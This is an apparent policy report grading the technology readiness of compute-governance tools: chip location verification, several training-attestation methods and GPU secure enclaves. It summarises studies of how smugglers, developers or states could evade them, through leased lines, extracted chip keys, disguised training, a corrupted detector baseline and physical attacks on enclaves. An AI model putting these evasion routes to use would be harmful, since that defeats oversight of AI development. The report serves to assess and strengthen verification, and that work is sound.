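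Coverage is still modest compared with the problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Three days after Nvidia's announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

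Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He and two colleagues asked whether each method of locating chips was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, another name for the delay-based method, met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is a good reason to prefer pings for routine checks, although Feldgoise warns that they have serious limitations. The simulation does not count towards the higher TRLs, however, because it is not a field test.

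### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips the bill covered (Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a later version of the bill in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which extends the deadline to one year and lists about four acceptable kinds of mechanism, including pings and periodic on-site audits. The Department of Commerce would decide which to require. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before an audit unless inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice.

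The committee's text requires the mechanisms to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This is a kind of readiness condition, but the passage names no test that a technique must pass. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) filed in June is closer to a technology readiness assessment. It would have the Secretary first identify mechanisms that could reliably show whether someone had diverted a chip, and report to Congress.

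In November negotiators were considering adding the Act to the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that using the defence bill to pass the Act is inhibiting debate on the proposal.

The dispute is partly about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing. The technology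 could be untested even if Foster's account is accurate, since engineers can be confident of building something that nobody has yet tested against smugglers.

The Act would also require fairly little of the technology. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by its supporters, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A mistaken location reading might therefore cause an unnecessary investigation, but the law would not require chips to shut down because of one.

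### The nine levels, applied twice

The table has separate grades for two uses of the method. BIS could use it to check whether a commercial reseller has moved chips to a restricted country, and parties to a treaty could use it to check whether a state is keeping its chips where it declared them. "Not shown" means there is no adequate public evidence, though a company or government may have some in private.

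| TRL | Catching commercial resellers | Verifying a treaty against a state |
|---|---|---|
| 1: basic principles | Reached. Researchers were analysing location from network delay in 2001, according to *D-GATE*. | Reached, on the same evidence. |
| 2: application formulated | Reached. Brass and Aarne describe the chip functions, landmarks and likely attacks. | Reached. Brass and Aarne include treaties among the uses, but leave the cryptographic design open. |
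| 3: proof of concept | Reached. The Osaka calculation uses measured delays, and the H100 prototype produces replies from a real chip. | Not shown. The proof would have to include a key that a state cannot extract. |
| 4: laboratory validation | Reached, though narrowly. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful H100 prototype but no measurements. | Not shown. Developers have yet to combine such a key with the timing system. |
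| 5: components tested in a relevant environment | Not shown. No published trial includes owners who try to evade the check. | Not shown. |
| 6: prototype tested in a relevant environment | Not shown. Reuters reports private demonstrations by Nvidia, without results. | Not shown. |
| 7: prototype in the operational environment | Not shown. Nvidia reports wide use, but not how well the tool detects diversion. | Not shown. No treaty body has tried the method. |
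| 8: finished system qualified | Not shown. Nvidia has published no qualification tests against smuggling. | Not shown. |
| 9: proven in operation | Not shown. There is no public record of diverted chips that the tool has found. | Not shown. |

Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs and would probably deserve TRL 7 or higher if its purpose were to help willing customers keep track of their own equipment. Its rating for catching smugglers is TRL 4 because willing customers are not a relevant environment for testing that use. Nvidia's new requirement may start to change that environment by bringing in companies that would not have chosen the tool.

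### Moving the reseller version to TRL 5

The basic timing test should work well against a reseller. Brass and Aarne worry about "dark fibre", unused cable that an owner can lease as a private line. They estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A private line avoids detours and congestion, but light inside it still travels at about 200 km per ms, so it cannot make a chip look closer than it is if the verifier uses that speed as the limit. It could do so if the verifier tries to reduce false alarms by assuming that every connection has ordinary internet delays.

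The method can also detect non-working copies of servers that an inspector might accept on sight, because the copies have no key and cannot sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men placed such copies in a facility, with the right labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment already shipped to China.

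The easiest way for a smuggler to evade location verification is to keep the chip from responding. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and the new owner may never connect it to the landmarks. A missing response is useful evidence only if the verifier knows which chips should respond, so both papers recommend a central registry of chips. Without one, an enforcement agency may learn a lot about honest customers but very little about stolen chips.

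To reach TRL 5, someone would have to test the chip's signing function together with landmarks and a registry, under conditions like those a smuggler would create. Independent testers could put some chips in declared locations and hide others across a border, then use the methods available to a reseller: added delay, leased lines, altered software and refusal to answer. The published results would need to include at least:

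- the share of correctly located chips that the system failed to clear, for each region;
- the share of diverted chips that it wrongly cleared;
- the share of chips that did not answer, and the reasons.

Testers need a large sample to show that the miss rate is low. If the system missed none of 300 independently hidden chips, they could be 95% confident that its true miss rate was below about 1%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 GPUs whose locations were reported correctly in each round of checks, which could overwhelm an agency with few inspectors.

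Such a trial could start at Lucid Computing's red-team test site. If the testers used Nvidia's finished tool instead of an early assembly of parts, good results might justify TRL 6 straight away.

### Why a state brings the grade down to TRL 2

Against a state, the security of the chip's private key matters more than the timing of its responses. If a government copied the key in a laboratory, it could install the copy in an ordinary computer next to a landmark. That computer would answer every challenge quickly and with a valid signature. The server would correctly calculate that the computer is nearby, but the chip could be thousands of kilometres away.

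Each chip has its own key, so the government would have to repeat the extraction for every chip it wanted to hide. That might be too slow for a large fleet, but a technique that works on one chip may well become routine on others of the same model. Brass and Aarne put treaty verification in their most demanding class of uses, where opponents have large resources and do not mind if others discover the attack. They say these uses need "provably secure" hardware or software.

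Current chips may fall well short of that. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years. They say the H100 seems to have protection against firmware rollback (reinstalling an older version that may contain known flaws), but that this protection is probably not secure enough.

A treaty may also require greater precision, such as confirming that a chip is in a particular data centre, whereas export controls mostly require confirming that it is outside a restricted country. To place a chip within 10 km, a landmark must receive a reply within 0.1 ms, so it has to be very close to the chip, and probably on the territory of the state under inspection. That state could then try to take over the landmark. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent location by about 700 km.

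The parties would also have to agree on who runs the system. Nvidia's current software relies on Nvidia's servers. BIS can accept that arrangement more easily than a rival government could, since the rival might suspect a US company of falsifying the results or collecting intelligence.

Even a secure system would locate only registered chips. Avellar and Grunewald compare this limitation with the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A state could similarly keep all its registered chips in place while training models on unregistered ones.

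To move the treaty version from TRL 2 to TRL 3, researchers would have to show in a laboratory that an AI chip can protect its key from a state. They would first predict how much time, money and equipment extracting the key would take. An independent laboratory with physical access to the chips would then try to extract it and publish how far it got. If a treaty body accepted Ansari's weaker standard, under which attacks by states need only leave traces, the experiment would also have to measure how reliably inspectors found those traces.

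A FlexHEG device might supply this evidence if its enclosure survived the same kind of attack, but more landmarks or more customers for Fleet Intelligence would not. Scher and Thiergart think adding location verification to a working FlexHEG would probably take less than a year.

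## What level has training attestation reached?

At least four methods are called "training attestation", and the public evidence puts them between TRL 2 and TRL 4. The best results come from small models or single chips in a laboratory. No published test comes close to the size of a frontier run, which trains one of the most advanced models on many thousands of chips.

The methods also check different things. Under a treaty capping the computation used to train a model, a verifier would have to confirm that each declared training run happened as declared and that the developer did no other training. Zero-knowledge proofs and re-running the training check declared runs, while external sensors and network taps are mainly for detecting undeclared ones. Signed logs from the chip could help with either task.

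If a treaty banned all large training runs, the verifier would only have to look for undeclared training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checking permitted training "arguably more technically demanding" than confirming that chips only run approved models, but notes that this approach would let some training continue.

### Re-running a sample of the training

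A developer trains a model by feeding it batches of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", which uses a log of this process as evidence. Shavit adapted the idea to regulation in 2023 with "proof-of-training-transcript" protocols. According to Ansari, Shavit regarded provably secure and efficient versions as future work. Recent versions work roughly like this:

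1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at each boundary. The checkpoint contains the weights and whatever else is necessary to resume training from that point. The log also lists the data for each segment.
2. The developer computes a hash of every checkpoint, combines the hashes into one short value and publishes it. Changing any checkpoint afterwards would change that value.
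3. The verifier picks segments at random, using a random number that did not exist when the developer published the value.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments. The verifier loads each starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

Repeating the whole run would not work as a check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models. A short segment with a fixed starting point is reproducible, apart from small rounding differences.

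If a fraction f of the segments is false, a random draw has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a genuine one, and k draws all land on genuine ones with a chance of (1 − f)^k. Therefore:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments, not the length of the run. If a developer had made up half the log, five checks would catch it about 97% of the time. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. The method is much better at detecting a large amount of hidden computation than a few altered steps.

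### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if every false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. If the comparison caught only half of them, 300 checks would give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Nguyen and colleagues cite later work on proof-of-learning in which attackers constructed false logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training.

It also assumes that honest segments pass. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and different chips add them up in different orders, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Tightening the tolerance gives a cheat less room to make changes but raises the risk of false accusations. If each honest segment had an independent 0.055% chance of failing, an honest developer would have a 15% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A single failure should therefore lead to further checks before anyone alleges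 a violation.

The re-running also has to happen on computers that both sides trust. The developer needs to know that its weights and data will not leak, and the verifier needs to know that the developer has not rigged the result. Scher and Thiergart call this shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building it as an open problem. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a plan for a verification cluster with strict limits on the data that can leave it. The plan aims to avoid relying on either side's chips, but the post leaves the details for later.

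Even if all these conditions hold, the formula covers only what is in the log. A developer could omit a training run, or declare code and data that disguise the run's purpose. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as another open problem.

### Tests of re-running

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They caught roughly the share of made-up segments that it predicted. Their full system took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model for a separate statistical test. Re-running took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. It was essential because the statistical test could not distinguish honest runs from made-up ones that replayed genuine statistics.

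*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. It considers a company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on new data. The main example is Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The verifier compares gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, and allows for the differences that honest re-runs produced on ten types of GPU.

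The researchers then acted as a dishonest provider. They skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old update, calculated at lower precision than declared and altered the data. The check caught every instance in the segments it examined. They also tried an attack that uses knowledge of the rules to make the largest change that will still pass. This attack changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions by Qwen3-4B when there was no check, but none when it had to stay within the check's limits.

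With segments of 2,000 steps, the same attack could also pass the older weight comparison and still change all the chosen predictions. Long segments are attractive because they require storing fewer checkpoints. Increasing the segment length from one step to 2,000 reduced storage for a million-step run from about 91 TiB to 46 GiB.

Su and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 14.3% when five verifiers each re-run 5% of the training. The estimate is for fine-tuning about 25 million parameters in one part of Qwen3-4B on a single GPU. They also fine-tuned about a billion parameters, but reported only that honest training still passed verification.

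The 5% sample is fairly small for catching rare cheating. It covers 25 of 500 segments, so if five segments were false, the verifiers would have about a 23% chance of selecting at least one. Su and colleagues compensate by requiring a deposit that the provider loses if it fails a check. This may well deter a company that wants to save on computing costs, but a state that wants a military advantage can afford to lose a deposit. The scheme also requires most verifiers to be honest and does not keep the data private during a check.

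The evidence supports TRL 4 for outsourced fine-tuning. It falls short of TRL 5 because Su and colleagues ran the attacks in their own laboratory and excluded attacks on the optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight updates. For a frontier training run, the same work is a proof of concept at TRL 3.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. A proof of training would remove the need for a trusted cluster. A state would find it about as hard to forge as a company would, because forgery would require breaking the cryptography, and physical access to a chip would not help. The developer has to reveal its training procedure, which may be a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025)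 explains that the procedure is effectively part of the public proof.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length and randomness of training and to each step's dependence on earlier ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system called Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers of weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years, and VGG-11 is tiny compared with a frontier model. Some researchers have moved on to language models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists VeriLoRA, a 2026 method for proving that a language model was fine-tuned correctly.

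Proofs about much larger models exist, but they prove something easier. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents proofs that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, produced a given answer. Liang and colleagues prove that a finished model achieves a certain score on test data that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A proof of this kind could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, but it would not reveal how much computation went into training the model.

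Kaizen supports a rating of TRL 3 for proving the training of small networks. For frontier models, the method is at TRL 2 because researchers have described the application, but the measured overhead suggests it is still impractical.

### Signed logs from the chip

In Shavit's design, as Ansari summarises it, firmware on the AI chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, hashes it, and stores the hash or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors later compare the logs from a sample of chips with the training the developer declared. It would be harder for the developer to leave a training run out of these logs than out of a log it kept itself, as long as it cannot alter the firmware or use chips that the inspectors do not know about.

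Barnett and colleagues grade on-chip mechanisms Low because there is no functional prototype. Chips with secure enclaves can already sign statements about their own state, but a signature does not show what a program is for. Baker and colleagues consider verifying the code and the location of models and data an unsolved problem when the owner may have disguised them, even if the chip's system software is trustworthy. Signed training logs are therefore at TRL 2.

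### Power sensors and traffic limits

An AI chip draws current in a pattern that depends on what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity, using a model with 168 million parameters. A detector trained on the patterns of permitted activity (answering prompts and sitting idle) flagged everything else.

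Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, including alternating it with permitted work and running both at once. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Detectors that learn from examples of training can be easier to fool. Kimpson cites two other studies from 2026 that tested such detectors against a disguise not included in their examples. Detection fell to 43% in the first study and to between 48% and 88% in the second, although an additional test fixed the problem in the second.

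The weak point of Kimpson's method is the recording of permitted work, because the operator could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely. The verifier would have no warning, because the detector raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training. Kimpson also did not test the method against an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector. The results support TRL 4 for monitoring a single chip.

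Another approach is to limit the traffic between servers. Servers that train a model together have to exchange gradients constantly, whereas servers that answer prompts can work separately. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two servers with a total of four NVIDIA A100 chips. Training Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, produced 2–3 GB of traffic per second. When the servers answered prompts or generated images or video, traffic stayed below 1 MB per second, apart from a spike when the model loaded.

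Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work alone and synchronise only occasionally. Synchronising every 500 steps cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sending 100 GB under a limit of 1 MB per second would still take about 28 hours, though newer methods may need even less communication. This test is also at TRL 4. The monitoring software ran on the servers being monitored, so in real use the owner would have to prove that they had not tampered with the readings.

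### Network taps

A traffic limit depends only on the amount of data, whereas a network tap usually copies the data so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two organisations, Ulyssean and Amodo, have prototyped physical taps.

Much of the work on taps focuses on inference. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* covers traffic between a data centre and the outside world, particularly answers to customers. Verifying training would probably also require taps on the internal links, where chips exchange gradients. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya lists unsolved hardware questions for those links, such as whether an optical signal needs amplification after a tap splits it, and recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration.

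A tap for training is at TRL 2. Prototype hardware exists, but the analysis of the captured data is the least mature part and sets the level. No public result shows a tap verifying a training run.

### Why there is no single level

The table gives training attestation two grades, one for the conditions of the largest public test and one for a frontier training run under a treaty, where the adversary may be a state.

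| Method | Largest public test | Attempts to cheat | Level in test conditions | Level for a frontier run under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Su and colleagues: fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters | Four shortcuts, and an attack designed around the check | TRL 4 | TRL 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Kaizen: VGG-11, about 15 minutes per step | The cryptography is meant to rule out false proofs | TRL 3 | TRL 2 |
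| Signed chip logs | None found | None found | TRL 2 | TRL 2 |
| Power sensor | Kimpson: one chip, a model with 168 million parameters | Five disguises and a corrupted recording | TRL 4 | TRL 3 |
| Traffic limit | Sarbakysh and Moskvin: four chips, a model with 8 billion parameters | One training method with little communication | TRL 4 | TRL 3 |
| Network tap for training | Prototype taps, without published results for training | None found | TRL 2 | TRL 2 |

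Ansari grades proof-of-learning and proof-of-training together as "requires R&D", or TRL 2–3. That is about right for a frontier training run but too low for a company checking a fine-tuning job, because there are working prototypes for checking such jobs by re-running the training.

A treaty that caps training computation needs ways to check declared runs and find undeclared ones. A design that combines re-running with power sensors could reach TRL 3 at most on current evidence, and one that also depended on signed chip logs would be at TRL 2.

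### Is a small model a relevant environment?

The sampling formula and the hashes work the same way at any model size, so a test with a small model on a laptop can show that the software implements them correctly. But several conditions that could make these methods fail appear only at scale.

In a frontier run, thousands of chips combine their partial results at every step, and the order may vary, which can change the rounding. Su and colleagues measured rounding differences between types of GPU, but not those that arise across a cluster of thousands. If differences between honest runs are larger at that scale, the verifier will have to loosen the tolerance, and attacks that failed against Qwen3-4B might succeed.

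The trusted cluster also has to be large. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days and divides the run into 30,000 segments. Checking 300 of them means repeating 1% of the work, which would take 200 similar chips another 100 days. The model might not fit on the smaller cluster in the same arrangement. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a possible solution for fine-tuning, which is to divide the log by model layer as well as training step, so that a verifier can recompute one block at a time.

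Storage needs also grow. At 12 bytes for each parameter and its optimiser data, a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up about 12 TB, so 30,000 checkpoints would fill 360 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues avoid storing every checkpoint by having the verifier draw its sample after each pass through the data. The developer can then delete the rest. A frontier developer may go through most of its data only once, so the sampling and deletion would have to happen at shorter intervals.

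The main problem with sensors is false alarms. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable rate, but if that rate were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to combine readings from many chips, and nobody knows yet how easily the combined signal would reveal hidden training.

Frontier training also differs in kind from most of these tests. Developers restart runs after hardware failures and sometimes change the settings partway through, and an accurate log has to record both. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates some of its own training data. Neither Su and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested re-running on reinforcement learning.

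A TRL 5 test would need only enough of a frontier cluster to demonstrate the critical functions. A few hundred linked chips training one model might be enough if the run included restarts and reinforcement learning, a separate organisation did the re-running, and a red team falsified some of the segments. Repeating the test with 8, 64 and 512 chips would show whether errors grow with cluster size. If errors stayed level, reviewers would have some basis for extending the result to a frontier run, but if they rose steadily, success at 512 chips would be weak evidence that the method works at 20,000.

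## Can a secure enclave on the market be unready for governance?

Yes. Nvidia has sold secure enclaves on its data-centre chips since the H100, and they are at TRL 9 for protecting a cloud customer's data. When a developer uses the same enclave to prove something to a regulator, the potential attacker is the enclave's owner. The public evidence supports about TRL 4 for this use, and only TRL 2 if the developer is willing to attack its own hardware.

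### How an enclave on an AI chip works

A cloud customer sends a model and data to a computer that somebody else owns. Encryption protects both in transit and in storage, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and at that point the computer's owner could read it. An enclave is meant to close this gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works on the H100 (part of the Hopper generation) and on the later Blackwell chips:

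1. Nvidia fuses a cryptographic key into each GPU, which gives the chip a permanent identity.
2. When the GPU starts, its hardware checks that Nvidia signed the firmware and refuses to run anything else. Nobody can alter the firmware after that until the next reset.
3. The server's main processor (CPU), made by Intel or AMD, sets up a "confidential virtual machine", an isolated environment that the server's operator cannot read or change. The GPU joins it, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.
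4. The GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings. The customer checks the report, and the GPU accepts work only if the check succeeds.

Nvidia runs a service that checks these reports, and Intel (2026) offers one that checks the CPU and the GPU together. Because the GPU depends on the CPU's virtual machine, a weakness in the CPU's enclave can undermine both.

Nvidia made the feature generally available in February 2024. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers adopting it, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

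### When the owner is the opponent

Cloud customers mostly worry about intruders, other customers on the same machine, and curious staff. The cloud company has little to gain from breaking into its own servers, and it keeps them in a guarded building. In governance, the verifier takes the customer's place, and the machine's owner may have a motive to tamper with it.

Nvidia did not design the enclave for this situation. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it should withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, but they exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Denial of service, which a cloud customer would experience as an outage, would leave a verifier without a report, and a cheat may find it easier to block a report than to forge one.

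The owner can also leave the enclave switched off, since confidential mode is a setting and the signed report covers only work done in that mode. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which permanent secure boot (the firmware check in step 2) would make the chip sign certificates for all its work, so the owner could not skip or delete any. Nvidia's current products do not do this.

A customer's need for privacy can conflict with a verifier's need for information. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing, but Ansari considers those counters the cheapest basis for metering computation.

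A failed check is also weak evidence of cheating. Nvidia has warned that a legitimate memory repair can make a Hopper GPU fail attestation, because the repair changes the measurements and older drivers do not recognise the new ones. A cloud customer can update the driver and carry on, but a rival state might mistake the same failure for tampering.

### Three adversary tiers

Ansari sorts the opponents of governance hardware into three tiers:

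- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly attack firmware and software, and signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop them.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** work in places where the authorities leave them alone. They could physically attack selected chips with equipment that is commercially available.
- **States** have specialised laboratories for taking chips apart. They might also get a backdoor built into an entire production run.

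Ansari doubts that even a state could physically attack thousands of chips one at a time, and considers the backdoor a more serious threat. Ansari would therefore accept hardware that is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would probably find tampering that affected 1% of the chips, provided they could recognise it.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also recommends tamper evidence as the next step. According to the report, this is sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. Later chips could move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections.

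The argument works better for detecting large training runs than for verifying single safety tests. A state might have to falsify reports from thousands of chips to hide a large run, but it might need to compromise only one server to fake a test result. If that server contained the only altered chip among 20,000, a random sample of 300 chips would include it 1.5% of the time.

Evidence of tampering also has to appear where the attack happens. A seal around the GPU won't show that the owner attacked the CPU next to it. A backdoor built in at the factory leaves no signs of tampering, so inspectors would have to compare the chip with its design.

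Tamper evidence also deters only owners who admit inspectors and fear being caught. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, a distinction separate from the opponent's resources. A state that wants to stay in a treaty has to hide any cheating. Someone who has bought smuggled chips is already out of the inspectors' reach and may not care what marks an attack leaves.

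### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said their attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because the attestation depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, reaffirms that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigation.

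AMD's responses to other findings show where it draws the line:

- In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declines to fix another attack that requires physical access.
- In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it calls a physical attack out of scope but provides mitigations anyway, the first of them in December 2025.
- In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, it fixes a flaw that a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, could exploit without touching the hardware.

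This policy is reasonable for a product that runs in guarded data centres, but it means the vendors did not design their enclaves to withstand an owner who attacks the hardware. Ansari quotes an earlier RAND report, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Stronger protection is still a research problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. The paper reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

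Outsiders also find Nvidia's enclave hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes this to the proprietary design and the scarcity of detailed specifications. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research labs to test their products. Both a formal readiness review and a rival government deciding whether to trust the chip would need much of this missing evidence.

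### How many chips an enclave can cover

Nvidia's release notes (2025) describe a mode in which eight Hopper GPUs share one confidential virtual machine. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, but this claim relied on a 2024 source and was already out of date.

In that mode, the GPUs do not encrypt the data they send each other. Nvidia left this encryption out to improve performance. A cloud customer may not mind, because the server is in a guarded building, but an owner who wants to cheat can access those links.

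Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode that also covers eight GPUs and encrypts the links between them. Nvidia's release notes from the same month still listed a limit of one GPU per confidential virtual machine for Blackwell. By June 2026, however, Intel's service listed multi-GPU attestation for both generations. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the enclave to a full rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to Tech Edition, the platform is now in production.

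Frontier training needs many racks. Nvidia is working on a data centre whose 27,500 Rubin GPUs would fill about 380 racks of this type. Tech Edition mentions technology that can encrypt traffic across racks, but a verifier would also need to know which racks took part in a training run and what each one did. No public trial has combined reports from hundreds of racks into evidence about a single run.

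The rack uses Nvidia's own Vera CPUs instead of Intel's or AMD's, so the 2025 attack does not show how well this enclave would resist an owner with physical access.

### Grading resistance as well as maturity

Cybersecurity researchers have already noted that a finished product can offer poor protection. *SMART* (2022), a method for assessing technology under the EU's network security directive, criticises TRLs as one-dimensional because they show whether a technology can go into production but not how well it meets its requirements. *SMART* calls this gap intolerable for cybersecurity.

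The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had already proposed a solution for privacy technologies. *Readiness Analysis for the Adoption and Evolution of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Hansen, Hoepman and Jensen, 2015) grades each technology's readiness and quality separately. Readiness has six levels: idea, research, proof of concept, pilot, product and outdated. Quality ranges from −− (very poor) to ++ (very good). A technology in a successful small trial might get "pilot+".

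An assessor first defines exactly what is being assessed, including the adversary. Readiness depends partly on simple thresholds. For example, a technology can count as a "product" once at least one is on the market. A board of at least five experts then judges readiness and quality, using measurable indicators such as the number of published papers or audits.

The quality grade combines nine characteristics. Hansen and colleagues treat protection as the most important, followed by the number of people and components a user has to trust. Speed and ease of maintenance also count, so the overall grade could hide a serious weakness in protection. Reporting the protection score separately would be safer for a governance mechanism.

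Hansen and colleagues tried the method on an identity card system called IRMACard and on Tor, software for anonymous browsing. ENISA (2018) later developed an online repository for such assessments.

Security certification also grades resistance to attack. The US standard FIPS 140 has four levels. For physical security, Level 1 requires little more than production-grade components. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals. Level 3 requires equipment to respond to intrusion, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the cover, and Level 4 requires it to detect intrusion from any direction. Tamper-evident governance hardware would offer the same kind of protection as Level 2, but an ordinary Level 2 seal is not meant to protect a device against a state laboratory.

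Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has assurance levels from 1 to 7 that indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. People often confuse these levels with the strength of the attacker that the product resisted, which is rated separately, from "basic" to "high". Evaluators estimate that strength from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take.

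This is more precise than naming a type of opponent, because two companies may differ greatly in skill. However, a Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product under stated assumptions. If one assumption is that the product sits in a guarded room, the certificate provides little information about what the product's owner could do to it.

### One enclave, four grades

The table shows grades for Nvidia's enclave on Hopper and Blackwell servers with an Intel or AMD CPU. The first row covers the use Nvidia sells it for. In the other three rows, a developer runs an agreed safety test on its own model inside the enclave and sends the signed result to a verifier. The protection scores use ENISA's symbols, but they are estimates made for this table without a board of experts.

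| Opponent | Public evidence | TRL | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who attacks a cloud server through software | The enclave is on sale, and vendors fix software flaws. | 9 | + |
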